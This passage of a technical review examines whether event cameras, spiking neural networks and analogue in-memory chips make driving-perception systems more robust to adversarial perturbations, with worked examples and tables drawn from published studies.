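A conventional network analyses each colour picture, and a second network updates the result as events arrive. The second network treats each event as a point in space and time, connects it to earlier points nearby, and recalculates only the parts of the network that the event affects. The program skipped about 73% of the possible updates because they would have changed nothing later in the network.

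The researchers tested the system on recordings of real drives. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes. Their best version scored 41.9 after one picture and the following 50 milliseconds of events. In a separate test of detection between frames, a detector using only pictures lost 10.8 points over those 50 milliseconds if it assumed objects stayed where they were, and 6.4 points if it assumed they kept moving in a straight line. A detector that also used events gained 0.7 points over the same period.

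The pair could register a change within 0.2 milliseconds, as fast as a camera taking 5,000 frames per second. It needed 64.9 megabits of data per second, 4% more than an automotive camera taking 45 frames per second, and its lowest accuracy between frames was 2.6 points better than that camera's estimated score. But an ordinary camera taking 120 frames per second came within 0.2 points of the pair, although it needed about 2.4 times as much data. At least on these recordings, the advantage of using an event camera over a fast conventional one was therefore mostly a lower data rate.

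That conclusion may slightly understate the event camera's benefit. The researchers made the labels by running a tracking program on the colour pictures and removing its mistakes by hand. A pedestrian too dark to appear in those pictures would probably have no label, so detecting that person would not improve the system's score. The between-frame test also left out objects that appeared or disappeared between pictures. On a separate set of such objects, event data raised the score from 33.8 to 37.2.

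The 0.2 milliseconds covers only the time until the sensor reads out a change. The fastest version of the detector took 9.6 milliseconds to run. Handling events one at a time required about 10,000 times fewer calculations than the rival methods, but on an ordinary graphics processor it was only 3.7 times as fast as processing the same events in one batch. When the researchers allowed for the time taken to analyse each picture, the system still scored 6.7 points more than the straight-line method. They did not let it control a car, so the test leaves out the delays in transferring data and acting on a detection.

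When a smaller version was tested on events alone, without the colour camera's contribution, its score fell from 37.3 to 14.0. Events mark where brightness changes but carry little of the colour and texture that help a network tell objects apart.

### Two pathways on one chip

Tianmouc, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, combines both kinds of sensing on one surface. *A vision chip with complementary pathways for open-world sensing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its two pathways, which are modelled on the division between slow, detailed vision and fast, coarse vision. One has 320 by 320 colour pixels and takes 30 detailed pictures per second. The other has 160 by 160 larger pixels that don't detect colour, and takes 757 to 10,000 readings per second, with less precision at higher speeds.

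The fast pathway transmits the difference between each pixel's present and previous readings, and the difference between neighbouring pixels, rather than brightness itself. It drops differences below a threshold and packs the rest into short messages. Unlike an event camera, it takes its readings at fixed intervals.

Comparing neighbouring pixels solves two problems with detecting change over time. A flash of light alters almost every pixel at once, which produces many false signals in a change detector, but it affects the differences between neighbours much less. In the laboratory, a flash disturbed the time differences but left the spatial ones intact. Comparing neighbours also keeps still objects visible. When the researchers parked their car facing people playing basketball at a tunnel exit, the time differences were of little use, but the spatial differences clearly outlined the bright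 part of the scene.

The chip measured light from 0.00271 to 8,040 microwatts per square centimetre, a ratio of about three million to one, or 130 decibels. It covered this range by combining four settings, a high and a low sensitivity for each pathway. When filming lightning at 10,000 readings per second, it sent at most about 50 megabytes per second, 90% less than a conventional camera would need at the same speed, resolution and precision.

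Yang and colleagues also drove a car fitted with the chip along public roads by day and night. They examined its detections in four difficult situations: a sudden flash, a tunnel with strong contrasts of light, an unusual object, and a dim, chaotic street with glare. The fast pathway took a reading every 1.3 milliseconds. The chip sent less than 80 megabytes per second and used an average of 328 milliwatts. After unit conversion, that data rate is roughly ten times the one Gehrig and Scaramuzza report, but the two systems differ too much in speed and precision for a fair comparison.

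In all four situations, detection was more accurate with both pathways than with either alone. The paper reports these scores in bar charts without giving the values. The comparison is only between parts of the same chip, so it doesn't show how much better Tianmouc is than a good automotive camera, or than a camera paired with an event sensor. All the recognition ran on a separate computer, using neural networks adapted from standard object detectors.

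One part of that software calculated how each area of the view was moving, took the average as an estimate of the car's own motion, and flagged whatever moved differently, without needing to recognise it. This could help with out-of-distribution objects, because a car can slow down for something it can't identify. The method depends more on the software than on the chip, but frequent readings make motion easier to follow.

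### The fly's motion pathway

Flies also detect movement from changes in brightness. Their photoreceptors pass signals to cells that separate brightening from darkening. Event cameras record the same distinction in the sign of each event. Later circuits in the fly compare neighbouring points to detect the direction of movement, and large cells deeper in the visual system combine these local signals over a wide area. These large cells' responses stay fairly steady when contrast varies or the scene is noisy.

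*A Bio-Inspired Visual Neural Model for Robustly and Steadily Detecting Motion Directions* (Zheng, 2025) simulated this pathway to find out what keeps its responses steady. The model smooths out isolated noise, sharpens moving edges by letting neighbouring cells suppress each other, and scales down its response where local contrast is high. On two sets of noisy test scenes, it raised the rate of correct detections by about 5% compared with earlier models inspired by animals. By one measure, its responses also varied 39% less on one set and 48% less on the other. The study did not compare the model with conventional networks trained on large collections of video.

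A vision system that responds steadily to natural changes in contrast may still be fooled by a deliberate pattern. Surface textures that switched between bright and dark fooled FlyNet, the model wired like a fly's motion circuits. An event camera would record those switches accurately and pass the misleading signal on.

### Three devices from 2026

Most hardware of this kind still consists of single components or simple arrays, as *CMOS‐Integrated Synaptic Photoreceptor Chip Inspired by Insect Visual Processing* notes. Three projects from 2026 show how far such devices are from a working vision system for a car.

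The first is a motion filter built from synaptic transistors, electronic switches that imitate the connections between nerve cells. Northeastern University's *This brain-inspired hardware could one day make autonomous vehicles safer* describes how the filter picks out regions where something has changed, so that later processing can concentrate on them. In simulated tasks, including driving and controlling a robot arm, the researchers reported a 400% increase in processing speed over more traditional systems, which taken literally means five times as fast. A faster filter doesn't make later stages better at recognising what is in a region, and they could miss a pedestrian who is standing still if the filter leaves that region out. Ravinder Dahiya, one of the researchers, expects the technology to remain in universities for now because suitable commercial hardware doesn't exist yet.

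Zhu and colleagues tackled glare with a light sensor that adjusts its own sensitivity. The sensor is a photomemristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the light and voltage it has received. It has a layer of titanium dioxide, which responds to light, and a layer of a conducting plastic that absorbs water from the air. Bright light warms the plastic and drives out the water, so the plastic conducts less well. In dim light the water returns and the sensitivity recovers. Earlier adaptive sensors also became less sensitive in bright light, but they still produced more current than in dim light. In this sensor, bright light can produce less current than dim light, so a bright background doesn't hide a faint object.

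According to Tkacik's account for Penn State, where one of the lead researchers works, the test array had only four by four sensors, each half a millimetre across. It viewed an "F" made of small lamps against a lit background. The sensors adapted to the light, but a conventional neural network still had to recognise the pattern. Its accuracy in mixed light was 91.3% according to the paper and more than 95% according to Tkacik. The network may also be unable to tell a dim patch from a very bright one, because both can produce the same current if the sensors' current first rises and then falls as light gets stronger.

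The third project comes closest to one of the hazards in the Tesla investigation. Zhang and Nurmikko used their event camera to view moving shapes through fog, cloudy water and a solid slab that scattered light. Fog usually changes more slowly than a moving object does, so a pixel that responds only when brightness changes by about 12% filters out much of the scattered light. The remaining events form a shapeless cloud. A spiking neural network, whose units build up input over time and then send brief pulses, turned this cloud into an outline and tracked its position.

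The fog chamber was 35 centimetres long and the water tank 30. The researchers measured how much they obscured the view by shining a laser of power P<sub>0</sub> through them and recording the power P that came out:

$$\text{optical thickness} = -\log\frac{P}{P_0}$$

The fog's optical depth, a logarithmic measure of how much light it blocks, averaged about 4. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, about 2% of the laser's power got through. The reconstructed shapes scored between 0.81 and 0.96 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match.

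The shapes were flat images of written characters and birds. In the tests with moving shapes, light crossed the fog once, from a projector or display to the camera. A car's camera would often have to rely on light that had crossed the fog twice, from the headlights to the pedestrian and back. In the tests with reflected light, the camera viewed stationary, flashing shapes through the solid slab.

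Zhang and Nurmikko ran the spiking network on a standard graphics processor, so the 18-fold energy saving they report over an equivalent conventional network is an estimate. The network processed a whole sequence in less than 15 milliseconds, but in one of the main experiments the sequence spanned 360 milliseconds. Their university lists further limits (Brown University, 2026). The object must move relative to the camera, and the sensor loses sensitivity in very dim light. The system also recovers only a silhouette, although that could still be enough reason for a driver in fog to brake.

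### What a better sensor leaves to the network

There is good evidence that these sensors can reduce failures caused by late input, pixels that saturate in strong light, and blur from fast movement. Late input is probably the least important of these for ordinary driving. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than half a metre during the 33-millisecond gap between frames. Human reaction time is around 200 milliseconds, according to Purdue University's *Robots Need Eyes Like Ours*, and in that time the car travels 2.8 metres. People are slower than the cameras already in cars, so speed can't be what makes human vision robust. People's wide range of sensitivity to light is a more plausible advantage.

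Classification errors come mostly from the network rather than the sensors. In the Tempe crash, for example, the sensors detected the woman well before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

A sensor's threshold also protects poorly against adversarial perturbations, because it would remove only some of the changes. Suppose an attacker prints an altered picture in which two neighbouring points were originally mid-grey (128 out of 255). With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise one to 136 and lower the other to 120. If the light from each point is proportional to its value, their log brightness differs by 0.125, which is enough to trigger an event at a threshold of 0.1 as the camera moves across the picture. In a brighter area, around 230, the same change produces a difference of only 0.07 and might not trigger one.

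An attacker who knew the threshold could concentrate on the darker areas. But an evaluator might miss this weakness, because a threshold gives the same output for most small changes and so can cause gradient masking. A fair test would use an attack designed for the whole system, including the sensor, and check it on printed objects in front of a real camera.

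## Spiking networks and the chips that run them

An event camera's pixels don't respond to changes in brightness below a threshold. Each unit in a spiking neural network also has a threshold, and it sends a spike only when its accumulated input reaches that level. Researchers hope that such networks will resist adversarial perturbations and use less energy than ordinary ones. The energy argument is fairly good in theory, but the evidence for robustness has weakened as attacks have improved.

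### A unit that leaks and fires

The usual building block is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It stores a voltage V and updates it at every time step:

$$V_t = \lambda V_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i\, s_{i,t}$$

Here s<sub>i,t</sub> is 1 if a spike arrives through connection i at step t and 0 if not, w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that connection, and λ is the fraction of the voltage that remains from one step to the next. When V reaches the threshold, the unit fires and V returns to zero.

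Suppose that the threshold is 1 and λ is 0.9, so a tenth of the voltage leaks away at each step. The table shows the voltage of four units that each receive a constant input:

| Input per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.08 (spike) | 0.40 |
| 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.19 (spike) | 0.44 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.24 (spike) |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

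The unit still fires at every third step when the input rises from 0.40 to 0.44, but lowering the input from 0.40 to 0.36 delays the spike by one step. The threshold therefore removes some small changes in the input and amplifies others, depending on how close the voltage comes to it.

The last unit never fires because its voltage levels off at 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, just below the threshold. Without the leak, it would fire at step 12. A leak can therefore remove a weak, steady signal completely, which would be useful if the signal came from an attacker.

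### Turning a picture into spikes

A program has to convert a photograph's brightness values into spikes. The most common method is rate coding, in which brighter pixels produce more spikes. The spikes can be evenly spaced or random, and *Efficient spiking convolutional neural networks accelerator with multi-structure compatibility* calls the random version by its usual name, Poisson coding. In this version, a pixel fires at each step with a probability that matches its brightness.

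Over ten steps, a mid-grey pixel fires about five times. Brightening it by 8/255 adds only 0.3 spikes on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 1.6, so a short run hides the change in any single pixel. But an attacker can change thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. This perturbation remains when later units add up the pixels' signals, while much of the random variation cancels out.

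Other codes preserve small changes. In time-to-first-spike coding, each pixel fires once, at step 255 − P, where P is its brightness from 0 to 255. A pixel at 128 fires at step 127, and brightening it to 136 moves the spike to step 119. This code is very sensitive to noise because it relies on a single spike, according to *System-level FPGA validation of a trainable and robust multiplier-free spiking neural network*. Many networks use direct coding, which feeds the original pixel values into the first layer at every step instead of converting pixels to spikes, so they can't get any protection from coarse input.

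Random coding may help with corrupted images. *Light-induced giant random telegraph noise in CuScP2S6/MoS2 heterostructures* describes a test on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, in which the randomness came from a device whose current jumps unpredictably under light. As the researchers added noise to the digits, accuracy fell from about 98% to 57% with a fixed code and from about 99% to 78% with the random one. Recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task, and the test did not include adversarial perturbations.

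### Training without a derivative

Ordinary training uses derivatives to work out how each weight affects the error, but a spiking unit's output has no useful derivative. The output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so the derivative is undefined there and zero everywhere else.

One solution is to train an ordinary network and copy its weights into a spiking one, setting thresholds so that each unit's firing rate matches the original unit's output. This works well, but *Spiking Neural Networks in Imaging* notes that converted networks have typically needed long runs and many spikes to approximate the original values.

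The alternative is a surrogate gradient, a smooth stand-in for the missing derivative. As *Adaptive and lightweight surrogate gradients* explains, the network still sends all-or-nothing spikes when it processes a picture, and training uses the stand-in only when it works backwards from the error to the weights. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, use a triangular one:

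$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial V} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma^{2}}\,\max\{0,\; \gamma - |V - V_{\text{th}}|\}$$

where V<sub>th</sub> is the threshold and γ sets the width of the triangle. If both are 1, a unit at 0.98 gets a derivative of 0.98 and a unit at 0.40 gets 0.40. The true value is zero in both cases. The stand-in is largest near the threshold, where a small change in a weight is most likely to create or remove a spike.

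The finished network runs without the stand-in gradient, but a gradient attack needs one. If the attacker chooses a poor stand-in, the attack may fail on a network that a better attack would break. This is a form of gradient masking, and it affects nearly every claim about how robust spiking networks are.

### Early claims of built-in robustness

Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, argued that coarse coding and leaky units protect a network without adversarial training. To compare ordinary and spiking networks of the same design, they attacked both with seven steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. They computed the perturbations against the network under test in "direct" attacks and against a separately trained ordinary network in "transferred" attacks.

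| Design and task | Ordinary, direct | Spiking, direct | Ordinary, transferred | Spiking, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 16.5% |

The spiking networks did better in five of the six comparisons, but none of them withstood a direct attack. The experiments suggest that coding and leak have some effect on robustness. Cutting the run from 150 steps to 50, which makes the code coarser, raised accuracy under a transferred single-step attack by about five percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.4 points. More leak raised accuracy under transferred attacks by three to six points. Spiking networks converted from ordinary ones had no leak and ran for much longer, and they were no more robust than the originals.

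Another of their experiments casts doubt on the strength of the direct attacks. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network reduced a spiking network's accuracy to 9.7%, while those computed on a second spiking network reduced it only to 17.0%. (The 9.7% is well below the 16.0% in the table for what appears to be the same attack, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Gradients that pass through the stand-in apparently produce weaker attacks, even against other spiking networks, so the spiking scores of 3.8% and 4.9% may be too high.

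Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks*, make more use of timing. They code the picture so that the information most important to the task arrives early, and let the network answer before the run ends so that it can decide before the effects of the perturbation build up. They also train the network to use the order of its spikes, and combine several codes to balance robustness against accuracy on unaltered pictures.

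They report up to twice the robustness of conventional networks on CIFAR-10. The size of that gain depends on the starting point, since the 2020 rise from 1.8% to 3.8% was also a doubling. Answering early isn't enough to make a network robust, because an altered photograph is altered from the first step. It helps if the early spikes carry information that is hard to change, and a fair test would let the attacker target those spikes.

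### Better stand-ins for the attacker

Schmolli and colleagues point out that evaluators commonly attack a spiking network with the same stand-in used to train it, which can make the network seem more robust than it is. They instead tried a range of stand-ins and counted the attack as successful if any worked.

Their networks were adversarially trained. They trained an ordinary network against perturbations of 2/255, converted it to a spiking network with direct coding and no leak, and then continued the adversarial training. For the CIFAR-10 comparison they had also removed 90% of the connections from both versions. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack:

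| Task | Network and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, adaptive gradient attack | 79.5% | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spiking, same attack with several stand-ins | 62.6% | 47.9% | 21.1% |
| TinyImageNet | Ordinary, projected gradient descent | 39.6% | 23.5% | not reported |
| TinyImageNet | Spiking, attack designed for spiking networks | 34.7% | 16.4% | not reported |
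| TinyImageNet | Spiking, projected gradient descent with several stand-ins | 25.8% | 8.9% | not reported |

On TinyImageNet, changing the attack nearly halved the spiking network's score at 4/255. The ordinary network was much more robust at both budgets, although the two were almost equally accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network also led at the two smaller budgets, and the spiking one led by only 1.8 points at 8/255.

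That small lead may be real, but a further test with Square Attack didn't show a consistent advantage. This attack needs no gradient, so it treats both networks alike. It tries many changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. After 5,000 tries at 8/255, the spiking network was still right on 36.3% of pictures and the ordinary one on 32.7%. But after 500 tries, the ordinary network was ahead, by 61.1% to 52.3%.

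Much of the converted network's robustness came from the ordinary network it was converted from. Spiking networks adversarially trained from scratch scored 7.1% to 8.8% under the adaptive attack at 8/255, compared with 21.1% for the converted network. Stronger adversarial training before conversion, at 8/255, raised the converted network's score under projected gradient descent from 26.1% to 40.0%. The record for conventional networks is about 75%, set by far larger networks trained on much more data.

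Other recent attacks also overcome most of the supposed built-in protection. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) deals with attackers who have the finished network but don't know which stand-in its developers used. The method calculates a suitable stand-in from the voltages inside the network, and the paper reports that it succeeded in 100% of attempts on ImageNet. Another attack in the paper succeeded 82% of the time on CIFAR-10 pictures converted to event-camera recordings, changing only 0.24% of the pixels.

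*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a single-step attack reduced an undefended spiking network to 5.92% accuracy. It attributes the drop to units whose voltage is close to the threshold, like the one at 0.98 in the example above, because a tiny change can make them fire. Its defence cuts the number of these units by 40% and adds noise to the rest of the calculation. This improved the scores, but noise can also weaken an attack by obscuring the gradient it relies on.

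However, *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one family of undefended spiking networks resisted attack about as well as several leading defences. Their gradients were zero for most pixels, and the researchers checked the size of the gradients to rule out masking. But another family of spiking networks wasn't as robust, so spikes alone can't explain the result. Greater robustness also came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. A sparse gradient could mean that few pixels affect the answer, or that the stand-in fails to show which ones do. An attack that uses no gradient would help distinguish between these explanations.

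### Four detectors for driving

A car needs a detector, which finds and labels every object in a scene, but until recently researchers had attacked only spiking classifiers. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) attacked four spiking detectors intended for driving. Three stopped reporting most objects, as ordinary detectors do when attacked. The fourth still reported a plausible number of objects, but nearly all of its reports were wrong.

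The fourth detector was also the only one suited to the strictest neuromorphic chips. The others had gained accuracy by using operations that such chips don't support.

The difference matters because a sudden drop in the number of detections is a useful alarm, and a car could respond by slowing down. A monitor that only counts objects would miss the fourth detector's failure. Other standard defences didn't carry over either. Filtering the picture removed many of the false detections but didn't restore enough correct ones, and adversarial training made the detector worse on ordinary pictures.

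Kang and Baek caution that one detector can't show whether chip-friendly design causes this kind of failure. The effect also faded under stronger attacks, which made the fourth detector fail more like the others. A strong attack that does less damage than a weak one can be a sign of gradient masking. Kang and Baek argue against that explanation, partly because perturbations made on other detectors had almost no effect on the fourth. They used everyday photographs instead of road scenes, so the result doesn't show how often a car would make such errors. The result is still a good reason to check what a detector outputs under attack, as well as how much its accuracy falls.

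### Chips and simulations

Spiking networks run either as simulations on conventional computers or directly on neuromorphic chips, according to *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*. The robustness results above come largely from simulations. Kang and Baek ran even the chip-friendly detector on graphics processors, and the spiking network used to see shapes through fog also ran on them.

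The chips have limits that don't apply in simulation. Kang and Baek list three limits for the most restrictive designs, such as IBM's TrueNorth: every spike must be 0 or 1, the chip can add but not multiply, and it can't multiply large matrices. Intel's Loihi 2 relaxes the first limit by letting a spike carry a whole number. Speck, a chip with a built-in event sensor, still requires every spike to be 0 or 1. Both chips work only with whole numbers, so a network's weights usually need rounding to run on them. Rounding could change how the network responds to an attack, so its robustness needs testing again on the chip.

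Some work has used real hardware. *Robust Trajectory Generation for Robotic Control*, a 2020 project on the first Loihi chip, studied robot movement and tolerance of noisy input. *System-level FPGA validation of a trainable and robust multiplier-free spiking neural network* used an FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Neither shows how well a spiking vision system on Loihi 2 would resist an adversarial perturbation.

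### Where the energy saving comes from

An ordinary network multiplies each incoming value by a weight and adds the result to a total. A spike is always 1, so a spiking unit only adds the weight. For chips made with an older, 45-nanometre process, Kang and Baek cite an energy use of 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an addition and 4.6 for a multiplication followed by an addition. A unit that sends no spike requires no additions.

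But a spiking network processes each picture over many steps. With these energy figures, a connection saves energy only if it carries fewer than about five spikes per picture (4.6 / 0.9). The full version of Schmolli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network produced about 276,000 spikes per picture from 277,000 units, or roughly one each. By this rough calculation, its arithmetic would use about a fifth as much energy as an ordinary network's. A network that ran for 100 steps would save no energy if its units fired on more than about 5% of the steps.

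The calculation leaves out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory and to process the original pixel values in the first layer. Schmolli and colleagues avoid comparing spiking with ordinary networks, because the result depends on how much energy each operation is assumed to use. Instead, they compare their full spiking network with a version that has 99% of its connections removed, and estimate that the小 smaller version uses 8.6 times less energy. Removing the connections also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.0% to 85.2%, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 27.9% to 22.9%.

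In the University of Waterloo's *Using our brains to advance the power and performance of AVs* (2024), Chris Eliasmith says his group's work with neuromorphic computers has already cut the power needed for perception and control tasks by a factor of 10 to 100, with no loss of accuracy. The announcement doesn't name the tasks or the hardware used for comparison. The group is working with Mercedes-Benz, and one of its aims is to use a pedestrian's body language and eye contact to judge whether they are about to cross. Eliasmith believes the benefits will extend to fully autonomous driving and make it more robust, but the announcement includes no test of robustness.

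## Analogue memory chips and co-design of hardware with algorithms

A neural network on an ordinary chip uses much of its energy fetching weights from memory. Analogue in-memory computing avoids most of this fetching by multiplying and adding with currents inside the memory devices that store the weights. The results are slightly inaccurate, and some researchers argue that the errors protect a network against adversarial perturbations. So far, the errors have mostly protected networks against attackers who don't take them into account.

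### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying a list of inputs (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix). An analogue chip does this with a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device is an adjustable resistor that keeps its setting when the power is off. Its conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a weight, and the voltage on each horizontal wire represents an input.

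The current through a device equals the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), and currents that flow into the same column add up (Kirchhoff's law). Column j therefore delivers

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}$$

where V<sub>i</sub> is the voltage on row i and G<sub>ij</sub> is the conductance where row i meets column j. Take a grid of two rows and two columns, with 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 on the second. With conductances in microsiemens and currents in microamperes,

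$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 4 \\ 5 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I_1 = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 2.5, \qquad I_2 = 0.2 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 8 = 1.6$$

The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once, and a grid with thousands of devices would also need only one step. Four kinds of physical error can change the result. The sizes here are invented:

| Condition | Column 1 | Column 2 |
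|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| Programming error: the first device is set to 10.5 instead of 10 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Drift: every conductance falls by 5% | 2.38 | 1.52 |
| Read noise: two readings in a row | 2.47, then 2.54 | 1.62, then 1.59 |
| Wire resistance: 2,000 ohms at the start of each row | 2.43 | 1.56 |

Wire resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the devices. The loss depends on the total current in the row, which depends on every weight in that row. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* that errors are therefore larger in larger grids and smaller when the devices have higher resistance.

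Programming errors and wire resistance cause the same error each time the chip processes the same input. Drift changes the result slowly, and read noise changes it at every reading. An attacker has to deal with lasting errors differently from read noise.

Chip designers usually try to remove these errors. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods such as error-correcting codes and bit slicing, which spreads the digits of one number over several devices. In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) instead retrained networks with a realistic model of the chip's errors so that the networks would learn to tolerate them.

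### Attacks on simulated crossbars

Roy and colleagues, from Kaushik Roy's group at Purdue University, asked whether the errors could be useful. They simulated three crossbar designs whose outputs differed from the correct values by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. To do this quickly, they trained a small neural network on data from detailed circuit simulations to predict a crossbar's output from its voltages and conductances. They then ran ordinary image classifiers, with no adversarial training, on the simulated hardware.

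The table shows accuracy on the 26% design under projected gradient descent at a budget of 1/255. The attacker always knew the network's weights. In the fourth column, the attacker assumed that the hardware was exact, and in the last column, the attacker ran each picture through the same simulated crossbar.

| Task | Unaltered pictures, exact chip / crossbar | Attacked, exact chip | Attacked, crossbar ignored | Attacked, crossbar used |
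|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 88.3% | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% / 55.5% | 5.8% | 28.5% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet | 69.6% / 62.5% | 0.4% | 10.3% | 0.8% |

Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker used the crossbar. On ImageNet, the crossbars then raised the number of pictures classified correctly from four in 1,000 to eight, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by seven percentage points. The attack budget was only an eighth of the usual one on CIFAR-10. At budgets above 2/255, the crossbars gave no protection even against an attacker who ignored them.

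Even the smaller advantage may be overstated. The attack ran each picture forward through the crossbar but calculated the gradient as if every multiplication had been exact, which could make the attack weaker. Against the most accurate crossbar, an attacker who ignored the errors reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 17.6%, while one who used a model of the 26% design reduced it only to 43.5%. Extra information should not make an attacker weaker, so the better-informed attack was probably using an inaccurate gradient.

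Square Attack, which uses no gradient, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 to 9.3% on exact hardware but only to 71.2% on the 26% crossbar. Roy and colleagues concluded that the hardware protects the network by changing its calculations, not only by hiding the gradient. This evidence is weaker than it first seemed, because the attacker tried out the changes on an exact chip and the search stopped as soon as a picture was misclassified. Many of the altered pictures may have been only just misclassified, so a slightly different network could easily get them right again.

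When the attacker could test changes on the crossbar itself, the advantage disappeared. With 30 tries at 8/255, accuracy was 66.6% on the 14% crossbar and 67.5% on exact hardware. The researchers limited the number of tries because the simulation was slow, and a longer attack would probably have lowered both scores. In another test, the attacker didn't know the weights but trained substitute networks on the 26% crossbar's answers. Perturbations computed on these substitutes reduced the crossbar's accuracy to 1.3%, while a similar attack on exact hardware reduced accuracy to 18.9%.

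Roy and colleagues also tested a simple software defence that rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels. On CIFAR-10, it was about as robust as the 26% crossbar against an attacker unaware of the defence (55.3% at 1/255), and it lost less accuracy on unaltered pictures. The crossbar's protection adds no computation, but an ordinary chip can imitate most of it.

The simulation gave the same output whenever the voltages and conductances were the same, so it left out most of the effect of noise that changes from one run to the next. A physical chip could therefore behave differently. In *The inherent adversarial robustness of analog in-memory computing*, Lammie and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier on a physical chip with phase-change memory, which stores each weight in the structure of a small piece of material. The classifier resisted several kinds of attack better on the chip,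 and some of the advantage remained when the attacker had full access to the hardware. The researchers attributed the advantage to a combination of random noise sources. This is better evidence for a real benefit than the simulations, although random noise also makes an attack harder to carry out properly.

### Adversarially trained networks on crossbars

A chip that gives some protection might still be useful if it adds to the protection from adversarial training. Tao, Roy and colleagues tested this combination on the 14% and 26% designs in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (2021). They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255.

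The chip's errors reduced accuracy more in the adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. On unaltered pictures, the 14% design lowered their accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for ordinary networks. The 26% design lowered it by 10.3 points, compared with 6.4, and one adversarially trained network lost 20.1. Errors in the earlier layers also affected later layers more than they did in ordinary networks. Adversarial training makes a network more tolerant of changes to its input, but evidently not of errors in its own calculations.

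Against projected gradient descent attacks, the crossbars raised robust accuracy by 5 to 10 points, but only when the attack's perturbations were allowed to be larger than those used in training. Tao and colleagues suggest choosing the chip and the size of the training perturbations together. A network trained against smaller perturbations could then be as robust on a crossbar as one trained against larger perturbations, and more accurate on unaltered pictures.

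However, the attacker in these tests always assumed exact hardware. Tao and colleagues attribute the earlier protection of ordinary networks to obscured gradients, and note that attacks with access to the hardware greatly reduced that protection. These tests included no such attack, so we can't tell how much of the extra 5 to 10 points is real.

### Separating stability from a hidden gradient

Training with noise can make a network more stable, but noise can also simply hide the gradient. An evaluator can separate the two effects by attacking the average output over many runs. For example, if the noise in a single measured gradient follows a bell curve and is five times as large as the true gradient at a typical pixel, one run gives the right direction, up or down, at only about 58% of pixels. Averaging n runs divides the noise by √n, so 100 runs reduce it to half the size of the true gradient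 and give the right direction at about 98% of pixels.

One check on a noisy network is to attack it using gradients averaged over more and more runs. If its accuracy falls to that of an ordinary network, the noise was only hiding the gradient, but if it levels off well above that, the noise has probably made the network more robust. A second check is to copy the trained weights to exact hardware and attack the network there. Any stability the network has learned should remain, as much of VOneNet's did without its artificial neural noise. A third check is to attack the physical chip without using gradients, allowing enough tries.

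An attacker can't average out lasting errors, because they are the same on every run, and so needs the chip or a good model of it. Rounding is also a lasting error. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), some studies find that moderate rounding makes networks more resistant to attack, while others find that robustness goes up and down as precision changes.

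Training a network with the chip's errors could produce the more useful kind of stability. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Mehonic, 2025) reports that this significantly improved adversarial robustness, even with limited knowledge of which errors the finished chip would have. *Adversarial training*, from the University of Tokyo, describes a similar plan to use errors in writing the weights, which would need no extra hardware. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for chips that compute with light. All of these defences need the same checks.

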